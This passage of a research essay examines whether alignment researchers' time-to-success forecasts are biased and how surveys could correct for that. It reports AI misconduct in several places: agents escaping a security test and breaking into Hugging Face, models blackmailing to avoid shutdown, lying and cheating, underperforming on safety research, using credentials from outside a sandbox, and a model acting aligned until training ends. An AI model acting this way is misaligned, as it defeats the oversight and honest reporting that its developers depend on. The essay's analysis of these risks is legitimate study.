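| Independent economists | Clients and the press | Being right when others are wrong | More spread, with little change in the average |
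| Stock analysts | Brokerages that sell shares | Optimism, and also accuracy | Too hopeful |
| Climate scientists | Other scientists | Restraint | Dangers understated |

Alignment researchers deal with all three kinds of audience. A safety researcher whose company is about to release a product is in much the same position as a stock analyst, and one who writes a popular newsletter is more like an independent economist. One who submits a paper to a machine-learning conference may want to appear as restrained as a climate scientist. A funder who knows only that a researcher cares about their reputation therefore cannot tell whether to lengthen or shorten that researcher's estimate.

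Feedback on alignment forecasts comes late, as it does for long-range climate projections. Brokerages could compare their analysts' forecasts with company results every quarter, which gave analysts a reason to be accurate even though optimism was also rewarded. Alignment researchers lack such frequent checks, so what their audiences reward can influence their estimates more.

Alignment is also a small field with few funders. The Blue Chip survey never had more than 81 forecasters in a year, but they sold their services to many clients with different needs, and an economist who lost one client could find another. If a few funders and senior researchers in alignment share a view of what a serious estimate looks like, other researchers have fewer alternative audiences, and their errors are more likely to be in the same direction.

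Alignment research has no agreed finish line, a problem with no good parallel in the other fields. A student either has or has not submitted a thesis, and a trial has a registered number of patients. An alignment team can narrow its goal and declare success while its critics say the original problem remains unsolved. Even after the work is over, the two sides could disagree about whether the team's estimate was too short. A target such as OpenAI's four years is also harder to judge as a forecast because it is partly a deadline that the team sets itself.

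### Why a correction factor does not carry over

The clinical trials do not provide a number that can be applied to alignment. Benjamin and colleagues recorded whether each trial was late, but not by how much, so a trial that overran by a week counts the same as one that overran by three years. Many trials also struggle to find enough patients, a problem alignment researchers don't have.

The ratio of actual to predicted time varied widely across the student studies. It was about 1.2 for the computer exercise, 1.6 for theses and 1.8 for the academic tasks in the second study. For an alignment agenda estimated to take 10 years, these ratios imply an actual time of 12 to 18 years, and a chance of success within 10 years of from 43% down to 28%. The studies don't show which ratio is closest to the right one for alignment, or whether the right one is in this range.

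In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends that people ask how long similar projects have taken and accept the answer, however "hideously long" it sounds. He limits this advice to work that is broadly similar to earlier projects. Benjamin and colleagues could calculate typical rates of recruitment and punctuality from more than 7,000 registered trials, but alignment has no such record because nobody has ever aligned a system more capable than its developers. A funder could compare alignment with other hard research problems, but the answer would depend on which problems they chose. Even the students' own records were a poor guide to the computer exercise. They finished it much earlier than they said they usually finished such work, so predictions based on those records would have been far too pessimistic.

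Anyone who applies a multiplier also assumes the project will eventually succeed. Four of the 37 students had still not submitted their theses two semesters later, so Buehler and colleagues had to leave them out of the averages. Research agendas probably fail much more often than honours theses do. Suppose a leader estimates 10 years and a funder multiplies this by 1.6 to get 16. In the lognormal model, the agenda then has a 59% chance of success within 20 years if every such agenda eventually succeeds, but only 35% if four in ten never do.

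## Whether pessimists or optimists about alignment have been right so far

Nobody can calculate how far alignment agendas usually overrun, because none has finished, but events have started to test a few forecasts about alignment. These forecasts bear on the last step of the credibility claim, that the gloomier estimates are further from the truth than the ones they replaced. The claim would gain support if pessimists' forecasts had kept turning out too gloomy, but if optimists had kept missing their targets, pessimism would look more like a correction to excess optimism.

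### OpenAI's four-year target

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) is the clearest optimistic forecast because it set a deadline. It aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years, a goal it called incredibly ambitious, and promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the money but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, writing in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that he didn't see how it made the hard parts easier.

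Leike also gave AXRP intermediate dates, which alignment researchers rarely do. The team wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, and to have mostly finished building one by mid-2026, leaving a year to align superintelligence. If AI improved slowly, the project might take longer, but the problem would be less urgent. The team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal for any other reason.

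The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, while Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never got close to the promised share. Executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year or 20% spread over four years.

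This is better evidence about OpenAI than about alignment. Leike's forecast assumed resources that didn't arrive, so the team's end is weak evidence about how long the work would have taken with them. It is stronger evidence about how likely the work is to succeed in time, which depends partly on whether a company keeps paying for it. If Leike pictured the plan going ahead and gave too little thought to what might interrupt it, he made the same mistake as Buehler's students.

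The deadline is still about seven months away. Even if we assume the whole field has taken over the target, the lack of a solution so far is weak evidence that four years was much too short. In the lognormal model used earlier, an agenda with a median of 4 years has a 56% chance of being unfinished after nearly three and a half years, and one with a median of 20 years has a 96% chance. Someone who thought the two medians equally likely in 2023 should now give the 20-year median a 63% chance.

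### What MIRI expected of language models

People who say pessimists have already been proved wrong mainly cite what MIRI wrote before language models worked well. In one essay, Yudkowsky described a genie that throws your mother out of a building when you ask it to get her out. Soares made a similar point in a 2017 talk using the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron and left out everything else he cared about. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

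GPT-4 generally does what people mean rather than what they literally say. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) concluded that MIRI should now consider alignment easier than it once did. He accepted that MIRI had always expected a capable AI to understand human values and had always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he argued that MIRI had also expected difficulty with an intermediate step, getting a machine to give people a usable test of which outcomes are good. He thought GPT-4 could already do this nearly as well as an ordinary person, and he was willing to bet that later models would do it better.

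Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He had stressed how complicated human wishes are because a complicated goal is harder to get into an AI's preferences, even if the AI can describe it well. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett had explicitly said he wasn't making. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said GPT-4 should make people much more hopeful only if someone could use it to solve part of the problem. He argued that a programmer can already write a short instruction to phone a random person and ask what is good, but that this doesn't align a superintelligence. Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair because phoning a person fails mainly when the person is much less intelligent than the AI.

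Barnett has a fairly good case about the old texts. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting human preferences "would be no easy task", and doing so turned out to be easier than that suggests. Barnett also quotes a MIRI researcher who admits that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language this well before it matched people at science. So MIRI was wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive, but it is less clear that it was wrong about how hard alignment is overall.

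How much progress on describing human values to a machine should raise MIRI's estimate of success depends on how much of the difficulty MIRI had attributed to that part. Someone might have thought success required both describing human values to a machine and making it care about them, and given the second part a 10% chance. If they had given the first part a 50% chance, seeing it solved would double their overall estimate, from 5% to 10%. If they had given it 95%, their estimate would rise only from 9.5% to 10%. Barnett and MIRI are arguing about which of these views MIRI held, and there is no obvious way to settle that without numbers from the time.

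Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. He said the success of deep learning was a huge reason for pessimism, because nobody can see how such systems work inside, and that the central role of language models was a small reason for hope. His view is coherent, but he explained it after the fact. John Wentworth did better by publishing a dated numerical estimate, though we still can't score it. In August 2020, he wrote in *Alignment By Default* that there was about a 10% chance of getting aligned AI if developers carried on with deep learning.

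### Hubinger's odds

Evan Hubinger has put odds on particular ways alignment could fail and later returned to them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he revisits three threats from a talk he gave in early 2024.

| Threat | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned agent | 5–10% | 1–5%, because models have grown a lot and this hasn't happened |
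| Further training by trial and error brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the real world produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the biggest worry, and companies have done little such training |

The fall in the first row supports the optimists, and also Hubinger, who had argued in early 2023 that this threat was unlikely. But it was always the smallest of the three threats, and the largest has hardly been tested. Hubinger argues that training on a long task, such as running a company, rewards a model for gathering resources and influence. Enough of this training could produce an agent with lasting goals of its own, which would have a reason to act aligned until training was over. Training would then stop correcting its goals, because its behaviour would already earn the highest reward.

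He thinks the evidence so far leaves open whether alignment is about as hard as inventing the steam engine or as hard as the Apollo programme. People can still read what current models write and see what went wrong, but they will lose that check once models do things that nobody can follow.

Hubinger had written that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. The sharpest objection came from a pessimistic commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, who replied that Claude had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to a human. He compared Hubinger to the builders of BACON, a small program from decades ago that looked for numerical patterns in data. They thought very highly of their results, and he said they could be so optimistic because their peers wouldn't shout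 them down. He said the same of alchemists and early psychoanalysts.

This is an argument for the social pressure criticised in the claim about credibility. If hopeful scientists go wrong because nobody with authority tells them to stop, a field that respects pessimists should make better forecasts. But all his examples come from fields where the optimists were wrong, and shouting people down would have worked just as well on optimists who were right.

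Hubinger answered that the comparison depended on the details of the imagined reflection, such as whether Claude would get credit for deferring to humans. Two people who have spent years on alignment had judged the same model, one calling it roughly level with a human and the other putting it a millionth of the way there, and neither proposed an experiment that would show who was closer.

### The case that alignment is easier than expected

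Adrià Garriga-Alonso is more hopeful than Hubinger. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, published in November 2025, he says he is "fairly convinced", though not certain, that AI systems are beginning to do what their developers intend.

Some of Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes from experiments that others took as warnings. In one, an AI trading agent under pressure made an illegal trade using inside information. The rate of misbehaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged this and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model was guessing what its bosses wanted rather than pursuing a scheme of its own. Breaking the law on such a guess still isn't very reassuring, but it is simpler to fix. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity, and its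 rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He adds that models write out much of their reasoning, cannot yet hide a plot there, and have never been caught planning to take over the world.

He expects each aligned model to help researchers align a slightly more capable one. He also suspects that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, which is close to the claim about credibility, but his technical evidence doesn't depend on this. "By default" overstates his view, since he forecasts that the present amount of work will be enough. In a reply to Hubinger, he gave Anthropic's staff much of the credit and said that if all alignment researchers quit now, himself included, "we'd be in terrible shape".

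Hubinger agreed that a single new model probably couldn't seize power. He was more worried that a misaligned model would help design its successor and align it to itself, so that the chain Garriga-Alonso relies on would pass on the misalignment. He added that, in his experience, Anthropic still depended heavily on people reading and checking what models do.

Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso also disagree about whether supervision will get harder with each successive model. If successive models can handle tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours, the gap between each model and the next grows from one hour to four when measured in hours, but stays constant when measured in doublings. Hubinger thinks the difficulty of supervision will grow roughly as the gap in hours does, while Garriga-Alonso and another commenter, who worked on an index of AI capabilities, prefer to count doublings.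 Nobody has tested which measure better predicts how hard supervision is.

Garriga-Alonso also cited an experiment in which non-experts and an AI assistant did better together than either did alone. Commenters replied that they did better because the people and the AI knew different things, so the advantage could vanish once AI was better at everything. In *Will we get alignment by default*, a debate that grew out of his essay, his opponent argued that there may be only one chance to get alignment right and that current methods are too weak to scale.

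Leike moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, and by January 2026 he was more optimistic than he had ever been. *Alignment is not solved* describes a worried memo he wrote to colleagues in 2025, after several new models had turned out to lie and cheat. He admits that the memo "didn't age well", and such admissions are rare among both optimists and pessimists. Anthropic tests its models by having one AI tempt them into misbehaving and another judge the result. By this measure, the models improved greatly between May and November 2025. A modest amount of extra training cut one family of problems, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to about zero.

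Outsiders can't check what the memo predicted. Still, it is a case of an alignment researcher who became too pessimistic and then noticed, and he had nothing obvious to gain by saying he had been wrong.

Leike also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. Anthropic spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress. One reader objected that if closely related models do most of the research, they will tend to make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent group to catch them.

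Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has found that methods for supervising AI with AI work better than he expected, but thinks much of this will stop working once models are far beyond human ability. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Neither denies that 2025 went fairly well, but both doubt that it shows what will happen with much more capable systems.

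### The events of 2026

In July of the following year, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were using an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scoring them. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that by coordinating, the agents could pursue goals that none could have reached alone.

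Hubinger, Leike and Garriga-Alonso had not forecast anything this specific. Hubinger came closest when he warned that if people gave misaligned models a lot of power, some models revealing their misalignment could lead others to reveal theirs. Garriga-Alonso had written that models cheated for higher scores much less than he expected, and that each release seemed to reduce the problem. The July break-in counts against that. But he had also said that people could fail at alignment many times, survive and learn from it, which so far describes the break-in quite well. Pessimists have long predicted that AI systems would seek access and resources whatever their goals were. The agents did seek access, though apparently to find out about a test and not to gain control of anything else.

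Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This was a step backwards from what Leike had described in January, when he wrote that OpenAI's latest model was about as well aligned as Anthropic's.

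The episode matched Leike's expectations in another way. He told AXRP in 2023 that if everyone agreed a system wasn't aligned enough, the company wouldn't deploy it. He was more afraid of a system that was probably fine but still worried a few experts, when each week of delay would lose a lot of money. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that anyone can safely release the companies' strongest internal models, so the companies may be closer to the case Leike feared than to the easier one where everyone agrees.

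Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, also reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which is uncomfortably close to Hubinger's worry about models that sabotage such research. Garriga-Alonso had predicted that models that seem aligned won't produce false safety results without leaving visible signs, but he explicitly excluded cases where models hold back effort, which he considered much less harmful.

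The best news for optimists came from Anthropic's tests of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Leike and Garriga-Alonso both expected developers to find problems like this and train them away.

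Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of the model considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment test. Hubinger had written a year earlier that models were getting better at recognising tests. Leike thought in January that this explained only a small part of Anthropic's progress.

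The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests. If they came from the same one, a model that behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test could cross the limits in 78% of the remaining scenarios and still have an overall rate of 3.1%. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 is anywhere near this extreme, but a low rate is much better evidence when the model can't tell it is being tested.

### Whether worried people make better forecasts

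One test is whether people who worry about AI have been better forecasters in general. In 2022 a tournament collected predictions from 169 people, including subject-matter experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records at predicting world events. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with participants' views on long-term risks.

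The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were in the short run and how worried they were about catastrophe by 2100. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the typical member of either group did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend.

The questions about AI progress look different. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

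| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Each of the four results was two to four times more likely on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65, but only independent results can be combined this way. Faster progress in AI would raise all four, so the true combined ratio is probably closer to two to four.

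Superforecasters tend to be less worried about AI than experts are. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, experts who were concerned about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds, but neither moved much towards the other.

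Faster AI progress makes every alignment agenda less likely to finish in time. Someone who expected slow progress in 2022 was therefore probably too hopeful about solving alignment in time, even if they were right about how hard it is. The tournament's resolved questions weren't about the difficulty of alignment, so they can't show who was right about that.

Mowshowitz goes further and says that people worried about AI have been "shockingly accurate", unlike critics who were continually wrong about what AI could do. The table gives this some support on AI progress. But forecasters expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, so expecting rapid change doesn't always lead to accurate forecasts.

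### Why the record settles so little

Most of what pessimists and optimists have said about alignment has no date by which it can be checked. "Alignment is extremely hard" and "alignment looks solvable" were both defensible in 2023 and still are. Even dated warnings are hard to judge when the event is unlikely in any given year. In November 2026 Mowshowitz quoted Paul Christiano as seeing a "material risk" of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and warned readers not to dismiss people like Christiano if no takeover happens in 2027.

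Arithmetic supports Mowshowitz's view. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe each year and another gives 0.1%, a year without a catastrophe is only 1.11 times likelier on the second forecast. Someone who began by trusting them equally would need about 22 such years to favour the second forecaster by ten to one. A catastrophe would settle the matter at once, but there might be no survivors to compare the forecasts. So a forecaster who is too pessimistic can go uncorrected for decades, as can one who is too optimistic if no catastrophe happens in that time.

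People on both sides have also changed their goal. In 2023 Leike told AXRP that an automated alignment researcher was only a step towards the goal of aligning superintelligence. In 2026 he wrote that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly", and that building a trustworthy automated researcher was enough. The new goal may be wise, but a team that adopted it could meet a four-year deadline it would have missed under the old one. OpenAI's original definition was stricter in that it required evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety communities.

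Pessimists' view of the hard part of alignment has shifted from specifying values to making an AI care about them, and then to making it care robustly. One commenter on Barnett's essay said current models do care about human preferences, and that the problem was always whether much more powerful ones would. To his credit, he said he would change his mind if there were a model that nobody could talk into misbehaving, even without extra filters.

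Pessimists have good reason to look ahead, since their main claim was about future systems rather than current models. In 2022 Soares described a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment fails to keep up. If he is right, we should expect years of well-behaved models first, and optimists who foresee gradual progress expect the same. Good behaviour now therefore favours the optimists only to the extent that pessimists would have predicted worse, which is why so much of the argument is about what MIRI meant in 2016.

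Some better tests are coming. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. In May and June 2026, the institute also surveyed forecasters for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asks how likely AI is to cause harm on various scales, including under different assumptions about how fast it improves. Those forecasts will show who judges the danger well, but testing who judges the research well would require the people who lead alignment agendas to write down what they expect to finish and by when.

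## How to correct estimates of time to success for both biases

Even if researchers agreed to write down such forecasts, someone would still have to work out how to adjust them. Pessimistic shading and researchers' optimism about their own agendas can push estimates in opposite directions, and a single number may reflect both. Three comparisons help separate the two biases.

| Comparison | What a gap would measure | What it would leave open |
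|---|---|---|
| Public and anonymous answers to the same question | Shading | Whether either answer is right |
| Estimates for one's own agenda and for other people's | Own-agenda optimism, or better knowledge of one's own work | Which of the two it is |
| Past forecasts and outcomes | Total error | What caused the error |

### An invented example

Suppose researchers in a survey typically estimate that other people's agendas will take 20 years to succeed when they answer publicly, and 16 years when they answer anonymously. Their typical anonymous estimate for their own agendas is 8 years. These researchers' past milestones took 1.5 times as long as they had forecast.

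Researchers are therefore inflating their public estimates by a factor of 20/16, or 1.25. The corrected estimate for their own agendas is 8 × 1.5, or 12 years. The surveyor shouldn't also divide this by 1.25, because the 8-year estimate came from an anonymous answer about a different subject.

That leaves a gap between 12 years and 16. Researchers may be too pessimistic about other people's agendas, or those surveyed may lead better agendas than the ones they judged. To find out, the surveyor could name a set of agendas and ask both the leaders of each agenda and outsiders about it. If every agenda counts equally in both groups' estimates, differences in quality between agendas won't affect the gap.

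If past milestones had taken three times as long as forecast, the corrected figure would be 24 years. The table shows what each estimate implies for a deadline 10 years away, using the same lognormal model as before.

| Estimate | Median years | Chance of success within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Own agenda, anonymous | 8 | 59% |
| Own agenda, corrected by 1.5 | 12 | 43% |
| Others' agendas, anonymous | 16 | 32% |
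| Others' agendas, public | 20 | 24% |
| Own agenda, corrected by 3 | 24 | 19% |

If all the agendas are of similar quality, researchers' anonymous estimates for other people's agendas are too long when the overrun factor is below 2 and too short when it is above 2. Above 2.5, even the public estimates are too short. The amount of shading is the same in every case, but removing it makes the estimate more accurate if the true time to success is 12 years and less accurate if it is 24.

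### Why none of the comparisons replaces the others

Anonymity can't remove bias from estimates that people have come to believe. Suppose senior researchers privately think success will take 16 years but say 20 in public, and newcomers believe the public figure. Once the newcomers have replaced the senior researchers, public and anonymous answers will both be 20, so the measured shading will be zero even though the exaggeration is as large as before.

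A record of past outcomes can correct an estimate only if the forecasts in the record were the same kind of estimate. Suppose the past forecasts came from grant proposals, in which researchers who privately expected 8 years wrote 6. If the work took 1.5 times as long as the proposals said, it took 9 years. Multiplying the private estimate of 8 by 1.5 would give 12, which is too high because part of the multiplier corrects for the 2 years the researchers left out of their proposals.

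Counting only finished milestones can also make the correction too small. Suppose six of a group's ten milestones are complete and took 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2 times as long as forecast, a median of 1.5. If the other four have already overrun by more than any of these, the median for all ten is about 2, so the corrected estimate rises from 12 years to 16 and the apparent pessimism about other people's agendas disappears.

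Ten milestones are also too few to estimate the factor precisely. If overruns vary as much as the lognormal model assumes, the true factor behind a measured 1.5 could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.8, which gives a corrected estimate of 6 to 22 years. Most milestones are also much smaller than an agenda's final goal, and nobody knows whether the two overrun by similar factors.

### Getting honest anonymous answers

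Some evidence from finance suggests that anonymity changes forecasts. Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* uses Thomson Reuters' switch to anonymous analyst research as a natural experiment. Compared with named analysts, the anonymous ones became less optimistic and more accurate, which suggests that they had shaded their forecasts somewhat toward the optimism their employers rewarded. The change was larger among analysts who were hard to identify from other sources, so anonymity may help less in alignment, where a description of someone's agenda may be enough to identify them.

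A lack of any gap between public and anonymous answers would be harder to interpret. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) reports that economists often seem to send anonymous surveys the forecasts they have already prepared for public release. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) cites direct evidence of this. When the European Central Bank asked its anonymous panel, more than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they submitted their latest available forecast instead of preparing a new one. An alignment survey could reduce this problem by asking about milestones for which nobody has published an estimate.

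Recruiting enough respondents is also a problem. Suppose the surveyor randomly assigns researchers to answer publicly or anonymously, and their estimates vary as widely as the lognormal model assumes outcomes do. The survey would need about 315 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting shading by a factor of 1.25. AE Studio's survey had about 125 respondents in total. Asking each person in both settings would require far fewer people, but respondents might remember their first answer and repeat it.

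A list experiment protects respondents even if they don't trust the surveyor. Half of them see three harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same statements plus "I have publicly given a longer estimate than I believed." The difference between the two average counts is an estimate of the share for whom the added statement is true. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) pooled the existing list experiments on sensitive subjects and found that the bias in direct answers was typically below 10 percentage points. With 50 researchers in each group, the margin of error could easily be 40 points either way, so this method also needs a larger field.

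People may take less care over anonymous forecasts, because nobody can hold them to their answers. The Philadelphia survey of economists gives each participant a code number, so researchers can follow a person's forecasts over time without publishing the name. An alignment survey could do the same and compare each person's answers with later outcomes.

Internal planning documents might be better still. Gemmi and Valchev found signs that professional forecasters exaggerate what is distinctive in their own information to stand out. They found little sign of this in the Federal Reserve's forecasts, which the Fed prepares for its own use and publishes five years later. A funder could ask research teams for the dates they use to plan hiring and computing power. Those dates might still be too optimistic, but the teams would have less reason to distort them.

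Removing shading can even make an average worse. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the wish to stand out made the economists' average forecast 30% to 100% more precise than the average of their true beliefs. Each economist gave too little weight to information they all shared, and their exaggerations partly cancelled out. Alignment researchers who all shade towards pessimism would not get this benefit.

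### Varying who asks

Bensinger worried that respondents might lean towards the answer they thought he wanted. To test for this, two organisations, such as an AI company and a nonprofit known for pessimism, can run a survey together and send every researcher the same questions, randomly choosing which organisation's name each researcher sees.

Studies of the public suggest that a survey's sponsor may have little effect on answers. In *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?*, Leeper and Thorson (2019) found no evidence that the quality of answers depended on whether the sponsor was a university or a marketing firm. In *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys*, Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014) expected dramatic effects from naming a partisan sponsor but found only minor ones in three experiments. However, alignment researchers may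 know the sponsor personally or hope to work for it, which is rarely true of the public.

Another method is to deliberately push answers in both directions. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, told some participants that they expected people to do more of a task than usual, and others that they expected less. Across 11 standard tasks, these hints moved behaviour by an average of about 0.13 standard deviations. Telling participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour moved it by about 0.6. In the lognormal model, these shifts would multiply an estimate of time to success by about 1.14 and 1.8 respectively. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that wanting to please the experimenter probably has a limited effect. But even the smaller shift would matter to anyone measuring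 shading by a factor of 1.25.

### Defining success

The wording of a question can affect estimates more than either bias. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which some AI researchers gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, while others gave the chance of this happening by fixed years. The combined 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The 50% date for automating all occupations was about 70 years later than the date for all tasks, though the two milestones seem nearly the same. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so a surveyor should use the same one in every comparison. Otherwise, a difference in format could be mistaken for heavy shading.

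Researchers should also agree on a dated milestone that an outsider can check. For an agenda that tries to detect hidden goals in AI models, the milestone might be that by the end of 2028 an independent team using the agenda's methods finds at least 90% of the hidden goals planted by another team, with false alarms in no more than 5% of ordinary models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) shows how to record expectations in advance. Before running the experiments, the project team asked twelve of the paper's coauthors to estimate the chance that an AI agent would meet a moderate standard of success, described in words.

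A checkable milestone may be much easier than the agenda's real goal. A method that finds planted goals could miss goals that arise naturally, and a team that knows the test may train for it. The surveyor should also ask how likely the agenda is to reach its final goal if it meets the milestone, and how likely if it doesn't. If the two answers are nearly the same, the milestone is of little use for the estimate that a funder cares about.

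### Paying for accuracy

When someone will check whether a milestone was met, a surveyor can use a proper scoring rule, which pays people the most on average when they report what they believe. One such rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and reduces the maximum payment by that proportion. If the maximum is $1,000 and a researcher thinks the milestone has a 30% chance, saying 30% earns $790 on average and saying 15% earns $767.50. The difference is only $22.50, so a researcher who expected to gain much from sounding gloomy would still understate the probability.

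*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward honesty when nobody can check the answer, and concludes that scoring against outcomes is better whenever it is possible. Scoring works even if there is only some chance of a check, so a funder could collect forecasts for many expensive tests and run a few chosen at random. This assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment, not how much it varies.

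Paying researchers according to how their forecasts score encourages overoptimism when failure could be catastrophic, because nobody expects to collect a payment after a catastrophe. Suppose a researcher gives an agenda a 50% chance of success by 2035 and thinks that half of all failures would be catastrophic. The payment matters to the researcher only if the agenda succeeds (50%) or fails harmlessly (25%). The most profitable forecast is therefore 50/75, or 67%, which is higher than the researcher's real estimate of 50%.

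Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for outcomes by paying people according to how close their group's median is to another group's. Lehmann describes a trial that randomly divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups. The group paid for predicting superforecasters' answers was more accurate than the group with no incentive and about as accurate as the group paid based on outcomes. In alignment, this method could reward the bias the survey is meant to remove. AE Studio's respondents overestimated their colleagues' pessimism, so researchers paid to match their colleagues would give more pessimistic answers than they believed.

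### The Bayesian truth serum

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), respondents give their own answer and predict what share of respondents will choose each answer. The method rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. If researchers predict that 70% will say an agenda needs more than 15 years and 30% will say it needs less, but the actual split is 55% to 45%, then "less than 15 years" scores ln(45/30), or 0.41, and "more than 15 years" scores ln(55/70), or −0.24.

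This can encourage honesty because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do. Someone who privately expects the agenda to take less than 15 years should therefore expect colleagues to underestimate how many agree, and so expect the honest answer to earn the larger reward. The method rewards people for reporting their beliefs honestly, whether or not those beliefs are accurate, so in the invented example it could at best recover the anonymous estimate of 16 years, not the corrected estimate of 12.

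The original version needs many respondents and works only with categorical answers, so a survey would have to offer ranges of years. Respondents can also gain by coordinating on a false answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the method can fail with only three respondents, and that the reward for honesty shrinks when people already know how opinion is divided. A small field that publishes its survey results would therefore weaken the incentive for honesty in the next survey.

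Few respondents understand the scoring, so most experiments have just told them that honest answers earn more. In one that Lehmann describes, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people making a real donation gave 44%. A third group, told that truthful answers would earn more, said 47%. Another experiment found a weaker effect, and only among women and inexperienced participants. What respondents are told isn't always true, because honesty is the best strategy only if everyone else is honest and the method's assumptions hold. Lehmann thinks the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any of these methods for practical use yet.

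### Why a fixed discount for pessimists fails

Each person's estimate needs its own correction, even though dividing every pessimist's estimate by 1.25 would be much simpler. Suppose three people each say publicly that an agenda needs 20 years. The first believes it and has a good record. The second privately thinks 16. The third leads the agenda, also believes 20, and has a history of taking 1.5 times as long as forecast. The best corrected estimates are 20, 16 and 30 years, but the fixed discount gives 16 for all three. Researchers who learned of the discount could also cancel it by raising their estimates, which would make those who stayed honest look too optimistic.

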